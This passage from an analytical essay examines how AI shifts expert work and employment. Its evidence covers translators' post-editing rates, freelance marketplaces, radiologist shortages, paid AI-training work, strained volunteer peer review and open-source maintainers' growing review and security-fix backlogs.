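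The larger pool of reviewers at that company may not reflect hiring either. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times and pull requests per active developer about 2.1 times, which implies that the number of people submitting code also grew by roughly half. The number of reviewers seems only to have kept pace with that growth. He and colleagues don't say how many people in either group were new employees and how many were existing staff, such as managers, who had started to contribute.

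Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment after firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less certain and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses differences in the timing of firms' contract reviews to study how Copilot affects headcount, hiring and departures by role and seniority. Employment data can show whether a firm has more senior engineers, but not how much of their time they spend reviewing code.

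These studies establish that the load on reviewers and the delays both increased, but none reports how many reviewers firms have hired as a result. The closest available figure comes from Newman and colleagues' survey, in which 31 percent of respondents said that they or others had responded to the pressure by assigning more people or hours to review. That figure doesn't separate people from hours, or new employees from colleagues moved off other work.

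## Translators, freelance writers and radiologists

Programmers have let AI write most of their code only since about 2025. Translators have had fluent machine drafts since neural machine translation arrived in 2016, and freelance writers have competed with ChatGPT since late 2022. Radiologists have faced predictions of their replacement for about a decade. Translators get less work and lower rates, and clients buy less freelance writing, but hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

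### Correcting the machine's translation

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation against the original text. A light post-edit only makes the translation understandable, while a full one should make it as good as a human translation. Post-editing is very close to the work Shipper describes, and it is no longer unusual. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* collects figures from successive European surveys, in which machine translation's share of professional work rose from over 30 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and over 50 percent in 2025.

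Translators did not always choose to switch to post-editing. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies that connect clients with freelancers stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and offered them post-editing instead.

Estimates of the time saved vary widely. *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Plitt and Masselot, 2010) found that translators of software texts worked 74 percent faster with an older kind of machine translation. For financial texts, *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli and colleagues, 2019) found a gain of about 60 percent from German into French but only 9 percent from German into Italian. Better models save more time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an experiment with 300 professional translators, found that each tenfold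 increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time per task by about 12 percent.

Whether translators gain from this depends on how far their rates fall. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) covered 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024. The table shows the average rates agencies paid them and how fast a post-editor must work, compared with translating from scratch, to earn the same per hour.

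| Languages | Translation, per word | Post-editing, per word | Speed needed for equal hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |
| English to Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 | €0.05 | 1.8 times |
| Dutch to French | €0.10 | €0.06 | 1.7 times |

At these rates, someone who works 74 percent faster earns about the same per hour as before, so nearly all of the saving goes to the agency and its client. A translator from English into French who is 60 percent faster earns 11 percent less per hour, and one who is 9 percent faster earns 39 percent less. Each average comes from 5 to 25 people, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the discount.

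Most of the freelancers thought post-editing should be paid by the hour, because some drafts need far more correction than others. Agencies nearly always pay by the word, so a translator who gets a bad draft does more work for the same pay. Only 21 percent of those who post-edit for agencies were satisfied with their income from it, while 67 percent of those who translate for clients directly were satisfied with their income from that work.

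About half of the respondents to Girletti and Lefer's survey offered post-editing, and for them it made up 27 percent of their workload on average. That is well below machine translation's share in the European surveys, perhaps because many translators also use machine drafts for jobs that clients still buy as ordinary translation. Translators who do this keep the time they save, at least until clients find out and ask for a discount.

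### Fewer paid words and fewer translators

The best evidence on employment comes from the years before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released its translation app, and found that translator employment did worse where more people used Google Translate. To check that the app was the cause, they also used an instrumental variable, a source of differences in app use that should affect translators' jobs only through that use. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short summary of the research, puts the loss at about 28,000 positions. These are jobs that would have existed without the app, so the profession could still have grown, but more slowly.

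More recently, the industry has shrunk in Europe. HitHorizons' *Europe’s Language Services in Decline* uses company data to show that the sector's revenue fell by 11 percent between 2022 and 2024, from €6.3 billion to €5.6 billion. The number of employees fell by about 5 percent, to 83,009, so revenue per employee fell too.

Inelastic demand for translation could explain the falling revenue, but so could clients switching to free tools and no longer wanting a translator at any realistic price. Revenue figures can't separate these explanations, but both are bad for translators.

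It is less clear which firms lost most. In the HitHorizons data, the 30 largest companies cut their staff by 44 percent while the rest grew slightly. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), however, small companies and freelancers were hit hard and large international firms suffered less. Neither breakdown is very reliable, because the survey mainly collects opinions from small firms and freelancers, and a few large reorganisations could distort the HitHorizons data. Both sources show that the industry's staff is shrinking. Almost one in four freelancers in the survey was considering giving up freelance work.

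Experienced translators have these worries too. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Almost half of the respondents had worked for more than 20 years, and most were certified. Of those who answered the question, 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 17.8 percent were undecided. Only about 18 percent of members started the survey, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond.

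The Canadian Press' *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau* reports that Canada's federal Translation Bureau processed 1.34 percent fewer words in 2022–23 and 7.78 percent fewer in 2023–24, with a further fall of 9.38 percent forecast for the following year. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, gives a 17 percent fall in demand for 2023–24, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The bureau attributes the decline to departments using free online tools and buying AI translation.

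The bureau then built its own tool, GCtranslate, and trained it on 8 billion words from its archive, a literal case of what Shipper calls the residue of human expertise. An early version translated more than 60 million words in its first three months, according to the Government of Canada's news release *GCtranslate* (2025). By 30 June 2026, the total had reached about 380 million words and 69 federal organisations had access, according to the government's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*.

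Canada's Translation Bureau plans to cut 339 jobs over five years by not replacing people who leave (The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026)). That is about a quarter of the 1,300 workers The Logic counts, although the cuts also cover managers and administrators. The final number may change with demand.

Semah (2026) reports in *Traduction* that, according to the latest federal budget, a person revises every GCtranslate text before use. After its first three months, the tool was translating about 32 million words a month. If a professional could revise 6,000 words a day, revising them all would take about 250 full-time workers.

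The bureau plans to shrink, so it evidently doesn't expect to employ them. The government introduced the tool for texts that "do not require linguistic expertise", and the civil servants who needed the translation probably do much of the checking. If so, the tool has created a lot of new review work, but little of it for translators.

### Harder texts at lower rates

Translators who still have work often get more difficult texts. The Balearic newspaper Ara Balears quotes Cuennet, a translator in Switzerland who now receives only difficult texts because clients put the easy ones through a machine. Cuennet's total workload has fallen. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, losing the easy texts should raise translators' pay, as losing the simplest tasks did for accounting clerks. But Jamie McLennan, president of Manitoba's association of translators and interpreters, told Semah that employers'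 use of translation software was lowering rates and tightening deadlines.

One likely reason is that the people who translated easy texts could also translate many of the difficult ones, so losing the easy work left roughly the same number of qualified translators competing for fewer assignments. Pay might recover once enough of them leave, but translators have had much less time to adjust than accounting clerks, who had almost four decades.

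Post-editing may also require less expertise than translation in some jobs, which would make it more like the inventory clerks' experience. The Financial Times contrasts subtitle translators, who now spend their time correcting machine output, with programmers, who spend more of theirs coordinating people and applying their own taste. But checking a translated contract still requires knowledge of both languages and some law, and a fluent mistranslation can be harder to notice than a clumsy one.

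### Freelance writing and design after ChatGPT

Clients on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr hire freelancers one job at a time. They can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so new technology should affect these markets before it affects payrolls.

Freelance writers got less work soon after ChatGPT appeared. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative AI on Employment* (2024), followed freelancers on Upwork and found that those in the most affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Freelancers with strong records did no better, and may have done worse. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), found that job postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to postings for work that AI could less easily do. After image generators appeared, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell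 by 17 percent.

Later and narrower studies found larger effects. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and puts the fall in online demand for skills such as writing and translation at 20 to 50 percent. Demand for AI-related work rose over the same period, and some of that work went to freelancers who build chatbots. They are experts too, but a copywriter can't quickly become one of them. The review also finds weaker demand for novices in work that AI complements, so a strong record may help more in that work than it did for the writers on Upwork.

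These studies measure jobs and earnings, but not how long a freelancer using AI now spends on an article or a logo. A writer who earns 5 percent less but finishes each job in half the time may be earning more per hour. Postings on a platform can also fall without a fall in the number of writers, since many have other clients or jobs.

### Moving the budget from freelancers to AI

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looks at the same market from the client's side. Stevens works for Ramp, a company that manages other firms' expenses, and used its payment records to follow thousands of businesses from 2021 to 2025. Across the whole sample, the share of spending going to online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses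 that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the second quarter of 2025.

Stevens estimated how far AI replaced freelancers by comparing firms that had relied heavily on the marketplaces before ChatGPT with firms that had used them little. The firms that had relied on them most spent only 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next group spent 30 cents more, though that estimate is statistically significant only in the last quarter. Stevens concludes that firms are substituting AI for labour at a small fraction of the cost.

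Replacing a dollar of human work may cost more than 3 cents. Relative to the least exposed firms, the heaviest users cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points and raised the AI companies' share by 0.8 points. Some of the other 14 points may have gone to Google's or Microsoft's AI, which the study leaves out, or to employees who took over the freelancers' work.

Some of the decline would also have happened without AI. A company that spent heavily on freelancers in spring 2022 may have been in the middle of a project, and its spending would have dropped when the project ended. Stevens ranked firms by their spending in that quarter, so the top group probably contains many such companies. Stevens acknowledges that this group's spending was even higher in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

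The study is therefore good evidence that firms moved away from freelance marketplaces while they were buying AI, but weaker evidence that AI caused the whole shift. It also doesn't show that total demand for labour fell. Stevens notes that firms may have hired people to deploy and maintain the AI, and his data don't cover that hiring.

### People hired to repair AI's work

Press reports have described a new trade in fixing AI output, which pays some experts well. The BBC's *I'm being paid to fix issues caused by AI* (2025) describes Sarah Skidd, a writer in Arizona who spent about 20 hours rewriting AI-generated website text for a hospitality company at $100 an hour.

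Repair jobs are unlikely to make up for the work lost. Suppose that writing the text for a website takes 40 hours and repairing an AI version takes 20. If clients give 30 of every 100 websites to AI, writers lose 1,200 hours of work. Even if clients hired writers to repair all 30, the writers would recover only 600 hours. Repairs could make up the full loss only if each one took as long as writing the text from scratch, or if cheap AI led many more people to start websites that later needed fixing.

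Many clients who switch from translators to AI never come back. In Bowker and Rodrigues's survey, translators commonly reported losing work to AI, but gave mixed and often uncertain answers when asked whether clients had returned after a bad experience with it. Clients who can't read the translation may not notice its mistakes, and others may notice them but decide they aren't worth paying to correct.

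### The radiologists who did not disappear

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) that Hinton now thinks he spoke too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and he believes he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. By then the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016.

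National figures also show that radiologists are in demand. Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Projected US Radiologist Supply*, counted 37,482 radiologists serving Medicare patients in 2023. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports record numbers of training places and record vacancy rates in the United States. She puts radiologists' average income at $520,000, up 48 percent since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 percent.

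Britain has a worse shortage. In its 2024 census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the country had 29 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needed, and expected the gap to reach 39 percent by 2029. The workforce grew by 4.7 percent that year, but demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8 percent.

Most of this growth in demand has little to do with AI. Older populations need more scans, hospitals have bought more scanners, and doctors now use scans to diagnose conditions they once examined in other ways. Americans had about 93 million CT examinations in 2023, 30 percent more than in 2007, according to *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2025). The supply of radiologists responds slowly because training takes many years and funded places are limited, while older radiologists retire or reduce their hours.

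Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) timed radiologists in Vancouver for *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* and found that image reading took about 36 percent of their working time. The radiologists spent the rest on tasks such as consulting colleagues, performing procedures and teaching.

### Less reading during a shortage

AI can save a lot of expert time where hospitals have organised the work around it. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast-cancer screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Usually, only the high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists, and one radiologist read the rest.

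Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, so experts spent much less time per woman screened.

A shortage allows this to happen without anyone losing a job. Suppose a health service needs 100 radiologists and has 71, which matches the British shortfall. If reading takes 36 percent of their time and AI cuts that time by 44 percent, the need falls by about 16 percent, to 84 radiologists. The service is still 13 short. If it had started with 100, it would now have 16 too many.

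The saving in this example is a generous estimate, because the Swedish saving came mostly from dropping the second reader. The United States normally uses only one reader for each mammogram, and most other scans also have only one. The shortage would also return if demand kept growing by 8 percent a year and the workforce by 4.7 percent, because growth would use up the 16 percent saving in between five and six years.

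While radiology posts are vacant, employment depends mainly on how many radiologists there are, and the time AI saves goes to shortening queues. Pay may also rise more slowly than it would have without AI, but this is hard to detect because nobody can observe what pay would have been. The forecast that the profession would soon disappear was wrong, but radiology is weak evidence for the paradox, because hospitals have hired more radiologists mainly to read a growing number of scans, and AI is not the main reason they order more.

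### What separates the three cases

A company that pays for its own marketing text or translation sees the full price of each job and can try a free alternative immediately. By contrast, a doctor orders a patient's scan, and an insurer or the state usually covers most of the cost. Cheaper reading might persuade a health service to fund more screening, but the usual link between lower prices and higher demand is weak here. Waiting lists matter more, since a hospital that reads scans faster already has patients waiting for them.

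Demand for translation itself has responded strongly to price. Civil servants have put hundreds of millions of words through GCtranslate, and they would probably never have sent many of them to a translator at normal rates. But those extra words take little or no expert time, just as mobile banking needs no teller. The same is true of writing when the client is content with the AI draft. In radiology, every additional scan has so far meant more work for a radiologist, at least in the Swedish trial and in ordinary practice.

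That is partly because a qualified doctor has to take responsibility for the result. Translators mostly lack this protection. Quebec reserves the title of certified translator, but clients can usually have anyone, or a machine, translate a text. Freelance copywriters have no protected title.

A required signature gives a profession only limited protection. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but most mammograms needed one radiologist instead of two. Health authorities could also relax the signature requirement if trials showed that AI alone did as well as AI with a radiologist.

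## New expert work, and who pays for it

A greater need for expert work raises demand for experts only if employers or clients will pay for it. A hospital that orders more scans pays radiologists to read them, but a scientific journal that receives more papers usually asks volunteers to review them. Shipper's argument that experts will have more to check and will attempt bigger projects is mostly about the need for their work. Whether experts gain depends on who pays for this work.

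### What people do with the time they save

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven occupations that chatbots could affect most, including accounting, law, journalism and software development. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other parts of their job. About 30 percent spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure.

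Some of this time went to work that had not existed before chatbots. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8 percent had taken on entirely new tasks because of them. The share was about 17 percent where employers encouraged or supported their use. Roughly 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35 percent checking AI output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent fitting the tools into the organisation's work. One in ten teachers who had not used chatbots also reported new tasks because of them, mostly dealing with students who had.

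Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out that, two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots had changed average earnings or recorded hours by more than 2 percent in either direction. The result held even for people who used chatbots daily or had taken on new AI-related tasks. Earnings did grow 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other workers, but these users were too few to shift the average, and people often change jobs for better pay anyway. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents spread.

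A Korean survey suggests that much of the time workers save with AI goes to rest. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in mid-2025. Those who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly used the saved time for leisure on the job.

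The Danish and Korean results are hard to reconcile. Danish workers may have been reluctant to admit in a survey that they were taking longer breaks. But people find it hard to estimate their own output, and random errors in those estimates would push the Korean correlation towards zero whatever workers did with their time. Another Korean result may matter more for experts. Twenty more years of experience was associated with about 1.9 percentage points less time saved, so the most experienced people had less saved time to put into ambitious projects.

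### More projects or longer days

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude in about 59 percent of their work, this additional work came to roughly 16 percent of everything they did. It included building data dashboards, writing more tests and documentation, exploring ideas that would not have been worth trying by hand, and fixing small annoyances they had long put off.

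Firms usually had a reason for not doing these projects before. Suppose a small repair would have taken an engineer four hours, at a cost of $400. The firm left it undone, so it was probably worth less than that. With AI, the repair takes 15 minutes and costs $25 of the engineer's time, which makes it worth doing. But the firm needs 32 such repairs to fill one engineer's working day. Projects like these improve a product without supporting many jobs. Shipper's example of the security firm that found a macOS flaw in five days is more promising, because people would have paid for that result all along and only the time it took had prevented it. Anthropic's survey doesn't show how many of the additional projects were of that kind.

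Experts can also end up spending more hours on their existing work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months of 2025 studying a 200-person technology company, observing employees and holding more than 40 interviews. They saw people work longer and also take on new tasks. Ye told Laura Counts that some of these tasks would previously have gone to a colleague, and that others would not have been attempted at all. Employees also sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers as saying that some were "reviving long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background.

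Often no manager had asked for this extra work. Employees found it exciting at first and tiring later, and Ye warns that managers can come to expect what began as extra effort. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows how expert work can grow without the employer paying for more of it.

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the scale, using an American survey in which people record what they did in the previous 24 hours. After ChatGPT appeared, the working week grew by about 3.75 hours more for people in occupations with high AI exposure (at the 75th percentile) than for people in occupations with low exposure (at the 25th). The high-exposure group gave up time for relaxing, socialising and travel. From 2004 to 2023, the same difference in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated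 with 2.25 more hours of work a week.

If ten people each work 3.75 more hours, their employer gets nearly a full-time worker's output without hiring anyone. Jiang and colleagues also found higher wage rates in more exposed occupations, so some of the extra time was probably paid. But hours grew most where workers had little bargaining power, and where competition forced firms to pass the gains on to customers.

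An increase of 3.75 hours is far too large to be consistent with the Danish records. Part of the difference may be unpaid evening work, which diaries include and payroll records don't. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, so they would have missed a change that affected everyone in an occupation. The American study measures how closely an occupation's tasks match AI patents, not who used AI, and it has only one full year of diaries from after ChatGPT's release. A modestly longer workday seems plausible, but 3.75 hours is a lot to attribute to chatbots when many of those workers had barely tried one.

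### Paid to train the next model

AI developers pay for one new kind of expert work. They pay professionals to write difficult questions and reference answers, and to grade and correct a model's output. They often recruit through platforms such as Mercor, which places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October.

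Most of this work pays much less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) counted 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with typical advertised pay of $35 to $150 an hour and a median of $50. Rates for similar work vary widely. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median rate for specialists in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, among roles open to US residents. AITraining.jobs is a job board that earns commissions on referrals, and its figures show advertised pay, not actual earnings.

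The contracts offer little security. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for people with a postgraduate background or two to three years of experience, offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then complete a short paid assessment. Those who succeed become independent contractors, and Mercor can shorten the project or end it early. Someone who kept the work all year would earn between $26,000 and about $62,000.

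Listings are a poor guide to the size of the market, because one advertisement may recruit a single person or several hundred. If each of the 4,968 roles were filled by ten people working 15 hours a week, together they would do the work of about 19,000 full-time employees. That is half the number of US radiologists who serve Medicare patients. This work would provide useful income for many professionals, but there would be little of it compared with the work in the occupations that AI affects.

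This work also tends to reduce the need for more of it. A lawyer writes a hard question about contract law once, and the developer can use it on every later model, whereas an editor has new reports to correct each day. Once models reliably answer the question, it is of little use for training or testing. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes the business as startups worth billions getting professionals to train themselves out of a career.

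Tests written by experts give some idea of how long this takes. Every reports that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions, rose from a few percent to about 44 percent in the year to May 2026. In Every's own test, a model must rebuild a badly written program. Two senior engineers wrote the rewrites used as the standard, and Every can reuse them for each new model. The best model scored 62 out of 100 in May, compared with the high 80s or low 90s for a senior engineer. Shipper expected models to reach that level within a year. A hard test may therefore stay useful for a year or two, and ordinary training tasks probably for less time.

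Shipper answers that people can always change the problem so that the models do badly again, which would keep creating work for those who write and grade new problems. That seems right, but each new problem has to be beyond what the latest model can do, so fewer people are able to write it. A generalist paid $50 an hour is likely to lose the work first, while a specialist in some neglected branch of law may be able to charge more for a while.

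### More papers for volunteer reviewers

Scientific journals rely on experts to review papers, mostly without pay, and AI has given them much more to review. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites estimates by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers produced 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts after adopting language models, depending on their field and background. These figures cover only adopters. If half of all researchers adopted AI and had previously been as productive as the rest, total output would rise by 12 to 45 percent.

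Publishers' figures fall within that range. Submissions to Elsevier grew about 20 percent in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature grew over 30 percent, to 3.1 million. Growth then accelerated on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal review. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 230,322 new papers there in the first eight months of 2026, 26.8 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Listings in mathematics rose 33.5 percent.

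Nee and colleagues compared output in mathematics with a benchmark built from other fields that had previously followed the same trend, and found that it was 11.9 percent higher. The share of authors with at least ten papers in eight months also more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.49 percent. The comparison doesn't prove that AI was responsible, and it understates AI's total effect if AI also raised output in the other fields.

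Reviewers haven't kept up. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, while the share accepted fell from 43 to 22 percent. For every 100 invitations editors sent in 2018, they sent more than 200 in 2024 and got only slightly more acceptances. Most of this decline came before AI could write a convincing paper. Volunteers were already doing roughly as many reviews as they were willing to.

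Mathematics shows how large the imbalance can become. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but mathematicians still have to check that the statement matches the problem they care about and work out what the result contributes. At a week per manuscript, this would take one person about 15 years. Celik and Al-Hashimi call this unfinished work verification debt, and argue that it becomes a liability once other researchers start building on results nobody has examined.

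### Achim's model of peer review

In Achim's model, which keeps the number of researchers fixed, making papers easier to write can reduce the amount of knowledge that peer review establishes. This can happen even without an excess of papers, which is the obvious explanation for the strain.

Researchers in the model know how good their work is, but the editor sees only each paper's scope, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. The editor decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of a given scope. Deeper review establishes more knowledge but takes more time, and ambitious papers also take longer to check.

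Researchers want reviewers to confirm their findings, so the scrutiny reserved for ambitious papers is attractive to everyone. Weaker researchers nevertheless stick to modest papers as long as

gain from being reviewed as an ambitious paper ≤ additional cost of writing one

Suppose the gain is worth 3 to a weaker researcher and the additional work takes effort equal to 4 on the same scale. That researcher writes a modest paper, and the editor can use scope to direct reviewers to the strongest work. If AI then halves the additional effort to 2, the weaker researcher benefits from imitating an ambitious paper, and scope no longer separates weaker researchers from stronger ones.

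The editor can respond by demanding a more ambitious paper. In this example, doubling the additional work would bring the effort required back to 4, but reviewers would have to check all of that work. The editor can also make imitation less rewarding by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny and modest ones more, until the gain falls to 2. Reviewers then spend too little time on the best research and too much on the weakest. Achim proves that keeping the original gap would eventually take more reviewer time than any fixed amount available. Therefore, once writing technology passes some level, further improvements never increase what a given amount of reviewing can establish, and may reduce it.

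The volunteers react to this. In the model, they give time until

cost of one more hour = φ × V/T

where V is all the knowledge that review establishes, T is the total time reviewers give, and φ is how much they care about being useful. AI has made a paper cheaper to write, but a senior researcher's afternoon is as valuable as before. When V falls, an hour of reviewing achieves less on average, so people offer fewer hours, which lowers V again. Suppose the cost of an additional hour rises in proportion to T, and one percent more reviewer time yields half a percent more knowledge. If worse use of reviewers' time initially costs 3 percent of V, reviewers withdraw about 2 percent of their time and the total loss grows to 4 percent.

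In the model, making papers easier to write can reduce verified knowledge only because the editor can't observe quality directly and loses a signal of it. There is some evidence that this is happening. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of publication among papers written with AI, but a higher chance among papers written without it. Prose isn't the same as scope, but editors may have relied on both to judge quality.

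Achim doesn't estimate how close science is to the point where the decline begins, and in some versions of the model the decline stops once the editor treats all papers alike. Achim also assumes that writing gets easier while reviewing does not. Better tools for checking, or better early information about quality, would increase both verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer.

Paying reviewers changes the result more fundamentally. Achim considers a market in which authors pay for the reviewer time they use. In that market, making papers easier to write never reduces the total benefit of research net of its costs, because authors pay for the checking their papers require. Volunteer reviewers receive no payment, even when reviewing becomes scarce. Their only reward in the model is the feeling of being useful, which shrinks as editors become less able to pick out good papers.

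### Open-source maintainers

Open-source software has a similar problem. Anyone may propose a change, but only a few maintainers can accept it, and many of them are volunteers. Shipper's example is OpenClaw, a project for building AI agents. According to Every, it had received 44,469 pull requests by 16 May 2026, including 12,430 since the start of April, or about 270 a day. Kubernetes, one of the best-known open-source projects, received 5,200 in all of 2022, or about 14 a day.

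If maintainers spent only ten minutes on each of OpenClaw's pull requests, the project would need 45 hours of review every day, or about eight full-time reviewers. Shipper rightly presents this volume as a sign of how much work now needs an expert, but it doesn't show that anyone has hired eight experts to do it. OpenClaw is also an extreme case, since people who contribute to a project about AI agents are especially likely to have agents write their code.

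Some maintainers have stopped accepting what they can't check. In January 2026, the drawing-software project tldraw announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The same month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended a programme that paid people for reporting security flaws. Stenberg explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that fewer than one in twenty of the reports received in 2025 were real. With AI, sending in a guess took almost no effort. The programme paid the people who found flaws, but the scarce labour was reading the reports, which volunteers did.

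### Security flaws found faster than anyone fixes them

The reports have since become much more useful, but the number of flaws is now a difficulty. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, and nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

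Repairs depend heavily on who owns the software. Microsoft, which sells its software and pays people to maintain it, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) on the website Krebs on Security. By contrast, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI has found, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent.

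Some of those repairs were probably under way, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the list. Even so, the gap illustrates need without demand. Each report describes work that a skilled programmer ought to do. But everyone who uses the software would benefit from the repair, so each company that uses it has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

### Queues, quick approvals and entry rules

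A paid service that gets too many orders can raise its price and use the money to hire, but volunteers can't. Suppose a group of volunteers can check 100 submissions a week and 120 arrive. After a year, 1,040 are waiting, and a new one will wait more than ten weeks. To keep the queue from growing, the volunteers must either spend a sixth less time on each submission or turn away a sixth of the submissions unread.

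Salaried reviewers face the same choice if their employer adds work but no staff. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, which draws on a panel discussion with managers in New Zealand, Tate and Yang estimate that the writer of a report used to do about 80 percent of the work and the expert reviewer 20 percent, and that AI has reversed the proportions. The reviewer's share can rise this much without any increase in the time spent reviewing each report. If a report took eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the same two hours of review become 80 percent of the work. The strain comes from the number of reports, since a writer can now send out several in a morning.

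Tate and Yang found that reviewers who couldn't keep up sometimes "let it go" and approved work they hadn't checked properly. Others burned out or left. Tate and Yang warn that employers may replace them with junior colleagues, who are more willing to trust AI and sign off quickly. One senior manager on the panel hoped to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. Such a firm needs more careful review but budgets less for it.

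Stricter entry rules save reviewers time, but a rule that excludes people they don't know also excludes some who do good work. A submission fee is less arbitrary. In a census of 500 economics journals that Achim cites, 22.6 percent charged one, and the median fee was $143. A flat fee discourages submissions, but in Achim's model it doesn't stop authors from presenting weak papers as ambitious ones, because the fee is the same for both. To prevent that, the fee would have to rise with the paper's scope. Fees would also be hardest on researchers with little funding, and reviewers would earn nothing from them unless the journal shared the money.

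## Employment and pay of senior and junior workers

Records of jobs, vacancies and pay show what work employers pay for, but they miss much of the extra work that AI creates for experts. For example, an open-source maintainer's backlog doesn't appear in payroll records unless somebody pays to clear it.

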